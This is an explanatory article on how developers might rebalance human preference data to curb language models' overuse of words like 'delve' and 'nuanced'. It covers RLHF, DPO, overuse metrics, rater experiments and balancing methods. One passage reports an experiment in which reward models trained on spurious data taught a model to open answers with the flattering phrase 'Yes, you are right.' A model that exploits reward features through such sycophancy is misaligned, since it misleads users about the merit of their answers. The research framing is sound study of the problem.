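# Rebalancing human preference data after collection to reduce lexical bias in language models

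## How human preference data trains a language model

Rebalancing preference data means changing the mix of human judgements in a dataset after collection, so that a language model trained on it does not learn an unwanted habit, in this case the overuse of particular words. ChatGPT uses "delve", "intricate" and "underscore" far more often in scientific abstracts than scientists do. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, identified 21 words that ChatGPT-3.5 overuses in abstracts and that had also become much more common in published abstracts since 2020. They found no evidence that the model's training text, architecture or algorithms caused the overuse, and mixed evidence that human feedback did.

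Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on sample answers so that it responds to questions, and finally train it on human comparisons between answers. The best-known form of this last stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes training on preferences as largely a matter of style and of subtle tastes that are hard to quantify, a description that covers word choice.

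### From rater to dataset

Human preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Paid workers called raters compare the responses, and they are usually not the users who later read the model's output.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA built a public set of 40,476 comparisons. The researchers took prompts from two collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different language models, out of a pool of 17, answer each one. Three to five raters then compared the two answers independently. Each rater graded the pair from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no zero, and wrote a sentence or two to justify the grade. More than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions took part.

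Wang and colleagues then combine the raters' grades for each comparison into one. They keep the three grades that agree best, average them and round the result. If four raters give +2, +2, +1 and −2, the result is +2, so the second response wins. Grades of +1, +1 and −1 would average 0.33 and round to zero, which is a tie. Ties stay in the published dataset but are not used to train the reward model. Wang and colleagues discard a comparison if any rater found neither response valid, or if even the three closest grades lie more than two points apart. This pruning takes place before any training and targets disagreement between raters; it does not take vocabulary into account.

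Preparing the ratings for training often removes much of the remaining detail too. Anthropic's early work on RLHF, for instance, collected ratings on an eight-point scale and then reduced each one to a binary label. Lambert also points out that the "chosen" label records only which response the raters thought better, so both responses in a pair may be wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from such labels, developers need a rule that connects a quality score to the chance of winning. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a score r and sets the probability that response A beats response B at

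P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds. If A's score is higher by 1, A has a 73% chance of being preferred, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it.

Nobody observes the scores themselves. Training estimates them by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly the current scores predict the labels:

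loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss for a pair is 0.69 when the two responses have equal scores, 0.13 when the chosen response scores 2 points higher, and 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower. When raters disagree, the average loss is lowest at the score gap where the predicted probability matches how often they chose each response. If they chose A over B in three comparisons out of four, that gap is log 3, or about 1.1, which gives A a predicted probability of exactly 75%.

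### Reward models and DPO

Developers can use the Bradley–Terry loss to train a separate reward model on the preference pairs, commonly in a single pass through the data to avoid overfitting. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that converts its internal state at the end of a response into a single score. The language model being trained then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. No rater sees these new responses, so their scores are extrapolations from the preference pairs.

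That is a reason for caution about how far to follow them, and the usual training objective builds the caution in:

maximise: average reward − β × (distance from the starting model).

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities for different responses have moved from their starting values. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two purposes for the penalty in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves variety, since a model trained only to maximize reward can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

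The objective has an exact solution, in which the trained model's probability for a response y to a prompt x is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting model and Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two responses start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the one with the higher reward ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. The same judgements can therefore produce a mild preference or a near-certainty, depending on β, which the raters don't control.

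Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, gets rid of the separate reward model. They solved the equation above for r, which gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term containing Z(x). That term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between scores, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that applies directly to the language model:

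loss = −log σ(β log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − β log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]).

Each ratio measures how much more or less likely a response has become since training began, and the loss falls as the chosen response's ratio rises relative to the rejected one's. Each update pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected response's down, and the push is stronger when the model currently ranks the rejected response higher. Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with the rejected one falling further.

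Standard DPO gives every label equal weight in the loss, whether raters strongly preferred one response or could barely separate the two. Some variants relax this, either by requiring a minimum lead for the chosen response or by assuming that a fixed share of the labels is wrong.

The two routes differ mainly in how directly the preference data affect word choice. A language model computes the probability of a response token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. A DPO update in favour of a response therefore acts directly on the probabilities of the words in it. With a reward model, a word must first raise the score, and reinforcement learning must then find and exploit that effect. Both routes start from the same pairs, though, so a change to the pairs can affect the model through either.

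### What the label leaves out

A label records which response the rater preferred, but not why. The raters in NVIDIA's project wrote down their reasons, but the Bradley–Terry loss has no term for them.

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, illustrate the difficulty of inferring reasons from choices with a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. An onlooker assumes that small classes or the liberal arts had something to do with it. Brown also comes earlier in the alphabet, but the onlooker dismisses that as a reason. A standard Bradley–Terry model lacks this background knowledge, so it treats all the differences between two options as equally plausible causes.

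Suppose a response's score is the sum of a credit for careful reasoning and a credit for containing "intricate". Suppose also that in every pair, the winner is the more careful response and the only one with the word. The gap between the winner's and loser's scores is then always the sum of the two credits, so a model that assigns 2 to care and 0 to the word has exactly the same loss as one that assigns 1 to each, or 0 to care and 2 to the word. More pairs of the same kind would not help separate the credits. That requires pairs in which greater care and the word do not occur together, and real datasets contain some of these but not necessarily many.

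A rater does not have to like the word for this to happen. In NVIDIA's dataset, the two responses to a prompt come from different language models. If the stronger model also uses "intricate" more often, the word will be more common in the preferred responses, even if no rater noticed it. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) built a tool for finding the features that predict raters' choices. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, they make the general point that a model can learn a feature that did not cause those choices.

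One solution is to let people immediately correct what a model infers from their choices. Wojtowicz and colleagues did this by showing participants plain-language statements of what a model would infer from each choice. The corrections improved predictions of further choices in two experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 participants and one on films with 449. Neither experiment concerned vocabulary, and the method requires the rater to be present.

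### Adjusting the data after collection

"After collection" means working with the existing ratings without going back to the raters. Cost is one reason to work this way. Lambert describes a contract of around $500,000, with data arriving over about six weeks, as small. Research teams without such budgets use existing public datasets or replace raters with an AI judge.

After collection, developers can adjust preference data in four ways. They can drop a pair, as Wang and colleagues did with comparisons that divided their raters. They can weight a pair, multiplying its loss by a number so that it counts for more or less than other pairs; a weight of zero is the same as dropping it. They can relabel a pair by swapping chosen and rejected or declaring a tie. Finally, they can add new pairs whose labels don't come from the original raters. A rule can sometimes supply these labels. For example,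 if a prompt asks for a poem in which every sentence starts with the letter g, the rule can label a response that follows the instruction as chosen and one that ignores it as rejected.

Dropping or reweighting pairs leaves the raters' choices in the remaining pairs unchanged, but it cannot supply a comparison that the dataset lacks. If no pair contains responses that differ in their use of "intricate", reweighting cannot show how raters feel about the word. Adding pairs can fill such a gap, but the new pairs rely on someone else's judgement. Relabelling alters the evidence most, because it replaces a choice that a rater recorded.

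Overruling people's preferences can still be worthwhile. Movva and colleagues found that users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against responses that refused a request, often in favour of toxic ones. After controlling for length, they found that refusing lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points. Relabelling the harmful examples raised the safety score on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, by 37% without reducing overall performance. This shows that correcting preference data after collection can change what a model learns. However, refusals are conspicuous and strongly disliked, whereas any preference for a word like "intricate" is likely to be weak.

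Juzek and Ward's proposal to adjust preference data to influence word choice builds on their 2024 paper, which compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2 model, one with fine-tuning and human feedback and one without. They measured how predictable abstracts by ChatGPT and by humans were to each version, using per-word entropy, where a lower figure means more predictable text. For the version without feedback, ChatGPT's abstracts and the human ones scored about the same, at 1.633 and 1.616. For the version with feedback, ChatGPT's abstracts were clearly more predictable, at 0.886 against 1.051. This is consistent with the idea that feedback teaches models the words they overuse, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of the other fine-tuning, or the effect of the overused words from that of other features of ChatGPT's prose.

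*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) reports an experiment in which people chose the abstract richer in suspect words 52.4% of the time. In their closing remarks, Juzek and Ward suggest two ways developers could intervene in preference datasets. Developers could recruit a more diverse workforce of raters, which would change the judgements at the source, or adjust datasets "post-collection to ensure greater balance".

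Juzek and Ward give no further detail on the second suggestion. They do not define balance, pick one of the four adjustments or test any of them. They also leave open whether developers should intervene at all. They think that depends on whose word preferences a model should reflect, since users may dislike words that raters prefer.

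## When a model's word preference counts as a bias

A model can overuse a word compared with how often people use it in the same kind of text, how often the model's base version uses it, or how often its readers want it. The base version is the model after it has learned to predict text but before fine-tuning and human feedback. Counting words can establish the first two kinds of overuse, but the third requires evidence about readers. The third kind largely determines whether a preference for a word is a lexical bias, which means a tendency to favour the word more than the content requires or the intended readers want.

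### Measuring overuse

Juzek and Ward built a measure of the second kind for their 2025 study. They took 9,853 abstracts published in 2020 from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and cut each one in half. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2-3B model then continued the text from the first half. Llama Base had only learned to predict text, while Llama Instruct had also gone through fine-tuning and DPO. For each word, Juzek and Ward compared the number of occurrences per million words in the two sets of continuations:

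LHF-Score = (percentage increase from Base to Instruct) / 1,000.

"Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million, an increase of 8,342%, which gives it a score of 8.3, the highest of any word. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million and scores 2.8. A text's score is the sum of its words' scores, so one "nuanced" outweighs many ordinary words.

Scores for rare words are based on very few observations. In a corpus of 2.3 million words, a rate of 0.6 per million is about one occurrence. If Llama Base had written "nuanced" once more, the score would have been about half as high.

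The LHF-Score does not use human writing, but Juzek and Ward also compared the Instruct continuations with the real second halves of the abstracts. Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than the human authors did. The first two senses of overuse therefore almost coincide for words that become more common after the base stage. This check does not cover words that the base model already overuses.

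Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, measured both comparisons on a larger scale. They sampled 42,000 PubMed abstracts from 2012 to 2021 and had base and instruct models from six families (Falcon, Gemma, Llama, Mistral, OLMo and Yi) continue them. From each continuation, and from the human original, they took a window of 50 tokens at the same relative position and recorded only whether a word occurred in it. The Lexical Alignment Score (LAS) is a difference between two shares:

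LAS = (share of model windows with the word) − (share of human windows with the word).

The Triangulated Preference Shift (TPS) brings in the base model as well:

TPS = min(instruct − human, instruct − base) − max(0, base − human).

Suppose people use a word in 10% of their windows, the base model in 12% and the instruct model in 20%. The instruct model's LAS is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. The TPS is the smaller of that 0.10 and the instruct model's 0.08 increase over the base model, minus the 0.02 by which the base model already exceeded human usage, so it is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06. If the base model had used the word in 18% of windows, the LAS would still be 0.10, but the TPS would be 0.02 − 0.08 = −0.06.

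"Suggest" is an example of this. Its average LAS is 0.096 for the base models and 0.093 for the instruct models, so the models overuse it relative to people, but no more after fine-tuning and feedback than before. Putting those averages into the formula gives a TPS of about −0.10. "Crucial" has an LAS of 0.053 and a TPS of 0.052, so nearly all of its excess appeared after the base stage, and preference data could have caused it. Preference data is unlikely to have caused the overuse of "suggest", but developers might still use it to reduce that overuse.

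### Topic words and function words

A word can score high on any of these measures without the model being biased toward it. "Radar" has an LHF-Score of 2.6, close to that of "underscore", but Juzek and Ward found that several of the sampled abstracts were about radar. Llama Instruct stayed on the subject in its continuations, whereas Llama Base did not. Texts about radar need the word, so training the model to avoid it would penalize the model for staying on topic.

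LAS and TPS are less prone to this error. A word counts only once per window, however often a continuation repeats it, and each continuation is compared with human text from the same abstract, which usually has the same subject. A few abstracts about radar among 42,000 would barely change either measure.

These measures have a different weakness, because very common words dominate them. "These" has the highest LAS, at 0.162, followed by the "to" that precedes a verb, at 0.123, and "this" comes fifth. The TPS ranking begins with "to", "these" and "this", and includes the comma in its top 20. Juzek and colleagues connect this with other research showing that language models have a syntactic style of their own. Such differences are real, but readers complain about words like "delve", not "to". "To" would also be an impractical target for rebalancing, since almost every response contains it and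 few preference pairs would differ on it.

The published scores for "to" are also slightly inconsistent. By definition, a word's TPS cannot exceed the instruct model's LAS on the same data, but "to" has an average TPS of 0.130 and an average LAS of 0.123. The two rankings must use slightly different estimates.

Restricting the LAS ranking to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs produces a more familiar list, including "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight", "crucial" and "enhance". Across all words, the instruct models in five of the six families are closer to human usage than their base versions, but on content words alone this trend reverses in four families and weakens in the other two.

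Even this shorter list misses the rare words that started the discussion. At 51.4 occurrences per million, "nuanced" would appear in at most 0.26% of 50-token windows, so its LAS could not exceed about 0.003. The twentieth content word on the list, "strategy", scores 0.044. Ratios handle rare words better. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) used the logarithm of the model's share divided by the human share, after adding half an occurrence to each count to avoid dividing by zero. When GPT-4.1-mini continued 100,000 English news sentences, it used "emphasize" in 5,180 windows, against 16 in the human text, which gives a score of 5.75. "Revolutionize" appeared 59 times against none and scores 4.78. But ratios can let topic words back in. "Conservationist", with 31 occurrences against none, ranks sixth on the same list.

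So someone still has to read through the list, as Juzek and Ward acknowledge about their own procedure. The list also has to come from the model being studied. Juzek found that the rankings for GPT-4.1-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku correlate at 0.85, but the rankings for GPT-4.1-mini and Google's Gemini correlate at only 0.46. Versions from the same developer can differ sharply too. In the abstracts that Juzek and Ward generated for their 2024 study, "delves" fell from 183 occurrences per million with ChatGPT-3.5 to 23 with GPT-4o-mini, while "underscore" rose from 18 to 1,365, compared with about 8 in human abstracts.

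### Do raters prefer these words?

Word counts can show that a word preference appeared after the base stage, but not that raters encouraged it. Juzek and Ward tested the link to raters directly in two experiments.

In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India and showed them pairs of abstracts that ChatGPT-3.5 had written for the same paper. One abstract in each pair contained at least three of the 21 overused words, and the other contained none. Across the 607 ratings left after exclusions, participants slightly favoured the abstracts without the words, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.174). In half of the 30 pairs, the abstract with the overused words had a form of "delve" in its first sentence. Participants chose the other abstract in about 58% of these comparisons, a significant difference from the control pairs (p = 0.023). In the remaining pairs, they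 favoured the abstract with the overused words by less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance.

This design put the overused words at a disadvantage. ChatGPT had to include words like "surpasses" even when they didn't fit the paper's topic, which sometimes made the abstract worse. Juzek and Ward also suspected that some participants already associated "delve" with AI.

The second experiment, in the 2025 study, avoided both problems. Juzek and Ward had GPT-4o reduce 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct then wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. They kept the 8,710 that were 90 to 110 words long and contained none of the 21 well-known words. For each original abstract, they paired the versions with the highest and lowest LHF-Scores, then selected the 30 pairs with the widest gaps. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring ones 1.7, at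 nearly the same length. The experiment therefore tested a preference for overused words without including "delve", "intricate" or "underscore".

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each participant saw 20 of the 30 pairs, plus five items that checked attention, language ability and general care. Juzek and Ward excluded 11 people who completed too few items, 158 who failed the attention checks and 18 who repeatedly answered too fast. This left 213 participants and 4,039 ratings, or about 135 per pair.

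The word-rich abstract received 52.4% of choices, significantly more than an even split (chi-square test, χ² = 9.4, p < 0.01). Juzek and Ward concluded that people systematically prefer such texts.

The statistics do not support such a firm conclusion. The chi-square test assumes that the 4,039 ratings are independent, but they came from 213 people who gave about 19 each. A participant who prefers formal prose would contribute many ratings in the same direction, and the test would count each one as independent evidence.

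Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They report an intercept of 0.524 with z = 33.20 and p < 0.001. Here the intercept is the estimated share of choices in favour of the word-rich abstract, and the z-value tests whether this share differs from zero. It would be very large even if participants had chosen by tossing a coin. The relevant comparison is with one half, and the published figures are enough for a recomputation:

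standard error = 0.524 / 33.20 ≈ 0.0158

z against one half = (0.524 − 0.5) / 0.0158 ≈ 1.5.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.13 and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 49% to 55%. The recomputation is not in the paper and uses rounded figures rather than the raw ratings. The best estimate is still a preference of two or three percentage points. The result does not show that raters are indifferent to these words, only that the experiment cannot rule out an even split once the analysis allows for repeated ratings. The standard error is about twice what 4,039 independent ratings would give, which is why the chi-square test seemed much more conclusive.

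Participants chose the word-rich version 52.4% of the time overall, but only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% on the other pairs. These figures imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out and put people off, as "delve" seemed to do in the first experiment. They had not planned this comparison and say that it needs more data.

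"Nuanced" rises more than any other word from Llama Base to Llama Instruct, so it should be the clearest example of a word that raters reward. If raters dislike it, developers cannot use the LHF-Score to identify the words that raters favour. However, the participants may differ from the people who rated Llama's training data, or "nuanced" may have become unpopular only after models began to overuse it.

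The experiment is also of limited use for rebalancing because it compared whole abstracts that differed in many words at once. Juzek and Ward accept that sentence structure or other features of style may have differed too. A developer therefore cannot learn from it whether raters favour a particular word, such as "underscore", or by how much. Even a firm result would concern the raters' taste in words, which may differ from that of the model's users.

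### Why raters might favour such words

If the slight preference is real, it could come from who the raters are or from how they work. Juzek and Ward discuss age, dialect and skimming, and other researchers have proposed that people generally like familiar text.

**Age.** Raters tend to be young, and almost all the words that models overuse were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward suggest that models may be speeding up an ordinary generational change in language by spreading the vocabulary of younger people. Juzek's later counts from news writing partly support this. In ten languages with data from 2012 onwards, many of the words he tracked rose slightly before 2022 and more steeply afterwards. But these counts don't show that the change is generational, because a word can become more popular with writers of every age. Showing that would require comparing how younger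 and older raters judge the same pairs, which Juzek and Ward leave to future research.

**Dialect.** Soon after "delve" became notorious, some commentators suggested that it was common in the English of the countries where raters live, particularly Nigeria. Juzek and Ward (2024) searched the International Corpus of English, which collects texts from different varieties of English, and found no sign that the overused words were especially frequent in any of them. This is weak evidence against the idea, because most varieties in the corpus have only about a million words. "Delve" occurs about twice per million words in a large collection of mostly news text, so a sample that size would contain only a couple of examples, and a moderate difference between dialects could easily go unnoticed.

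Juzek found that GPT-4.1-mini overuses verbs meaning "emphasize", "stress" or "highlight" in 24 of 34 languages, including Czech, Finnish and Turkish. A preference in one variety of English would not obviously produce that pattern, but it could do so indirectly. Juzek thinks habits learned from English feedback may carry over because multilingual models represent different languages in a shared space.

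A rater who is short of time and skims an unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) lists time pressure among the common causes of unreliable ratings, because it encourages raters to rely on superficial features. This is consistent with the finding in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias* (Ming, Hernandez and Juzek, 2026) that instruct models generally use a larger proportion of content words from French and Latin, such as "enhance" and "multi-faceted", than base models do. English speakers have long associated such words with formality and status. However, the researchers call a shift towards a "language of prestige" only one possible interpretation, and their division of words by origin is coarse.

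The rater experiments were not well suited to testing this explanation. Juzek and Ward discarded ratings that took less than 40% of the estimated minimum reading time, a cutoff of about 15 seconds for a pair of abstracts totalling 1,500 characters. They also removed everyone who failed the attention checks. These sensible precautions exclude the people most likely to skim. If skimming causes the preference, it may be stronger among hurried professional raters than among the participants who remained. Comparing quick and slow ratings of the same pairs would test this more directly.

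**Liking for familiar text.** Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what they can read easily. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour conventional responses, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write the reward that raters' choices imply as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + noise,

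where r_true is the real usefulness of response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that a base model gives the response. If α is above zero, raters choosing between two equally useful responses tend to pick the one that the base model finds more likely.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, an earlier NVIDIA dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both responses answered the same prompt and had equal correctness scores. They estimated α at 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero. The predicted chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points when the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below its average to one above.

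They also examined four preference datasets with five base models and found that the chosen response was the more likely one in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. Not all of those choices were human, since GPT-4 had labelled one dataset and another mixed human and machine labels. Language models may have a similar preference. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research in which model judges favoured text they could easily predict, whoever had written it.

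This is much stronger evidence of a preference than the 52.4% in Juzek and Ward's experiment, but it concerns whole responses. Matching pairs on correctness also doesn't control for other qualities, and predictable text may simply be clearer.

Typicality bias is also a poor explanation for the rarest overused words. A word gets a very high LHF-Score by being nearly absent from the base model's output, as "nuanced" was. The base model presumably gives such a word a low probability in most contexts, so raters who preferred high-probability wording would tend to avoid it. The explanation works better for common academic words such as "research", "study" and "finding", which rank high on the LAS. Juzek and colleagues interpret the prominence of these words as models amplifying wording that was already typical of scientific writing.

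### Other differences between base and instruct models

All four explanations assume that the raters' choices caused the overuse. As with the Llama 2 models in the 2024 study, comparing base and instruct versions cannot establish this, because Llama Instruct also differs in its fine-tuning, tool-use training and safety measures. Juzek and Ward argue that none of these is known to cause lexical overuse, so human feedback is the most plausible source. Ming and colleagues are more cautious about TPS, despite its name. They use "preference learning" for all training after the base stage, and they state that the score cannot prove a cause or separate fine-tuning from preference training.

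That separation is possible for models whose developers release a copy after each stage. *The One-Word Census* (2026) used such copies to find out when models start giving the same answers. At every stage, each model answered each of 96 short prompts 20 times, and the study compared its answers with those of 105 other models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the distance from the other models' answers fell from 5.88 bits to 2.44 after fine-tuning on sample answers. It then fell only slightly further, to 2.18 after DPO and 2.15 after reinforcement learning.

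In response to one prompt, "Pick a word", the OLMo base model never answered "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. The answer appeared after fine-tuning, then fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. In this case, preference training weakened a verbal habit that fine-tuning had introduced. However, choosing a word on request is not the same as overusing it in prose, and two smaller models never gave this answer at any stage.

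Other studies differ on how fine-tuning affects the variety of models' answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that fine-tuning can make answers more or less varied, depending on the model and the data. The training stage that reduces variety may therefore differ between models.

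The same uncertainty affects research on turns of phrase. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) extends the human-feedback explanation from words to emphatic self-correction, a rhetorical figure. It acknowledges that this is an inference, since it compares human text only with text from instruction-tuned models. *Not X, but When* (2026), by contrast, examined separate training stages for a similar construction in Mandarin, using 12 open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Ten used it fewer than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.94 times in human writing and 2.38 to 8.68 times in commercial models. A pattern that is strong in commercial models may therefore be missing from the small open models in which researchers can trace its origin.

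Juzek and colleagues propose two more direct tests for individual words. Researchers could check whether the words with a high TPS in OLMo are also favoured in its fine-tuning and preference data, all of which is public. They could also train models on data with a known amount of bias towards a word and measure how much of that bias appears in the output.

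## What it means for preference data to be balanced on a word

The "greater balance" that Juzek and Ward suggested for preference datasets could reasonably mean two things. Marginal balance means that a word appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses. Conditional balance means that the word doesn't affect which response raters choose when response quality is held fixed. A dataset can have either without the other, and developers who aim for the wrong one can teach a model to avoid a word that raters never favoured.

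### An example with 200 pairs

Both kinds of balance depend on discordant pairs, in which exactly one response contains the word. If both responses contain it, or neither does, the pair adds equally to the chosen and rejected counts.

Suppose a dataset has 200 discordant pairs for "intricate". The response with the word is better in 120 pairs and worse in 80, perhaps because a stronger model wrote more of the responses that contain it. Raters pick the better response 80% of the time, whatever its wording.

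| | Response with the word wins | Response without it wins | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word is in the better response | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Word is in the worse response | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| All discordant pairs | 112 | 88 | 200 |

The word wins 112 times, or 56%, although no rater cares about it. The data are in conditional balance but not in marginal balance.

The assumed 80% is realistic, if slightly low. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) cites agreement rates of 76% for judgements of summaries and 73% for general instructions. If two raters each independently pick the better response with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 73% therefore implies a p of about 84%, and 76% implies about 86%.

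A developer who sees only the word's 56% win rate might weight the pairs until the word wins and loses equally often, 100 to 100. Each of its wins then counts for about 0.89 of a pair and each of its losses for about 1.14. The weighted data penalise the word, because the better response wins 75.9% of the time when it has the word but 83.6% when it lacks it.

The Bradley–Terry model gives the size of the penalty. Trained on the original pairs, a reward model that can recognise quality assigns the better response a lead of log 4, or about 1.39 points, and assigns the word a value of zero. Trained on the weighted pairs, it assigns the same 1.39 to quality but −0.24 to the word. It would then predict that the response with the word wins only 44% of comparisons between equally good responses, as far below 50% as the original 56% was above it.

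A reward model that could not detect quality at all would instead assign the word +0.24 on the original pairs and zero on the weighted ones, so marginal balance would be the right correction for it. Real reward models detect quality imperfectly and fall in between.

Now suppose raters like the word. They pick the response with "intricate" 85% of the time when it is the better one and 25% of the time when it is the worse one. That response then wins 102 + 20 = 122 of the 200 comparisons, or 61%. Of the 11 points above an even split, 6 come from quality, as before, and 5 from the raters' liking for the word. Removing only the effect of that liking would lower the share to about 56%. Weighting the data to 100 wins and 100 losses overcorrects, and changes the word's credit from +0.32 to −0.13.

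Marginal balance can also hide a bias. If raters like the word just as much but it appears in the better response in only 80 of the 200 pairs, it wins 68 of those pairs and 30 of the other 120, for a total of 98. A developer who checked only the word's share of wins would find 49% and miss the bias.

### Why the two kinds of balance conflict

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, studied a related choice for models that classify text. A spurious feature predicts the labels in the data but should not guide the model. Developers can require a model's predictions to be independent of the feature overall, or independent of it among texts with the same true label. Fairness research uses the same two conditions. For example, a lender can approve loans at equal rates for two groups overall, or at equal rates both among people who would repay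 and among people who would not. If repayment rates differ between the groups, a lender whose decisions predict repayment better than chance cannot do both.

Veitch and colleagues show that the two conditions are generally incompatible and that the right one depends on what caused the association. They warn that enforcing the wrong one may discard useful information or fail to remove the model's dependence on the feature. Their argument for the overall condition assumes that the feature is unrelated to the parts of the text it does not affect. That assumption fails for the 200 pairs, because both the word and the better answers come from the stronger model.

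Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tested both conditions on a fixed phrase. In their prompts, a user suggests the correct answer to a question but is unsure of it. The researchers put "Yes, you are right." at the start of the chosen response in 80% of pairs and of the rejected response in the rest. They trained reward models with a penalty for scoring responses differently depending on whether they had the phrase. One version applied the penalty to all responses together, and the other applied it to chosen and rejected responses separately.

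After reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, all 50 sampled answers to 92.67% of test prompts contained the phrase. The overall penalty reduced this share to 62.64%, and the separate penalties reduced it to 19.78%. When classifying the sentiment of film reviews, however, the separate penalties lowered accuracy from 70–78% with the ordinary reward model to 55–69%, while the overall penalty raised it to 85–90%. Neither penalty was consistently better, and both acted on the reward model's scores during training, not on the mix of pairs.

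The phrase experiment also shows a limit of conditional balance. The chosen response gave the correct answer whether or not it had the phrase, so the phrase made no difference to the choice once quality was fixed. The model learned the phrase anyway, partly because Wang and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on the chosen responses, most of which began with that phrase. A fixed phrase may also be easier for a reward model to detect than a correct answer.

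For preference pairs in particular, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive how DPO comes to reward a spurious feature. They use a simplified model and assume that score differences stay small. For one word and one measure of quality, both coded as +1 when they favour the chosen response and −1 when they favour the rejected one, their result reduces to

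weight on the word ∝ s − k × q.

s is the average for the word, q is the average for quality, and k is the average product of the word and quality values, which is positive when the word tends to appear in the better response. The first term is mean bias and the second is leakage from quality. Moya and colleagues stress that leakage occurs even under marginal balance, when s is zero.

In the original 200 pairs, s is 0.12, k is 0.20 and q is 0.60, so the two terms cancel and the weight is 0.12 − 0.20 × 0.60 = 0. Weighting to 100–100 balances the marginal counts, which sets s to zero but doesn't remove the opposing term, k × q. Since k is now 0.13 and q is 0.58, the weight becomes about −0.08. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, acknowledge the same limit in their method, which cancels the average difference in style between chosen and rejected responses but not the leakage.

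### Screening a vocabulary

Developers who do not know which words to examine can test every word in the dataset. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, use a standard statistic for this:

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n).

For preference pairs, n is the number of discordant pairs, p̂ is the share of those pairs that the word wins, and p₀ is the share expected by chance, which is one half. A word that wins 112 of 200 discordant pairs has a z of 1.7, which would not be significant even if no other word were tested.

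Testing thousands of words requires a stricter significance threshold. At a 1% significance level, about 280 of 28,000 balanced words would appear unbalanced by chance. Gardner and colleagues screened a vocabulary of that size and applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For a two-sided test, which detects both favoured and disfavoured words, this raises the required z from 2.6 to about 5.1.

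| Discordant pairs | Share needed, one word tested | Share needed, 28,000 words tested |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 68% | 86% |
| 200 | 59% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 51.3% | 52.5% |

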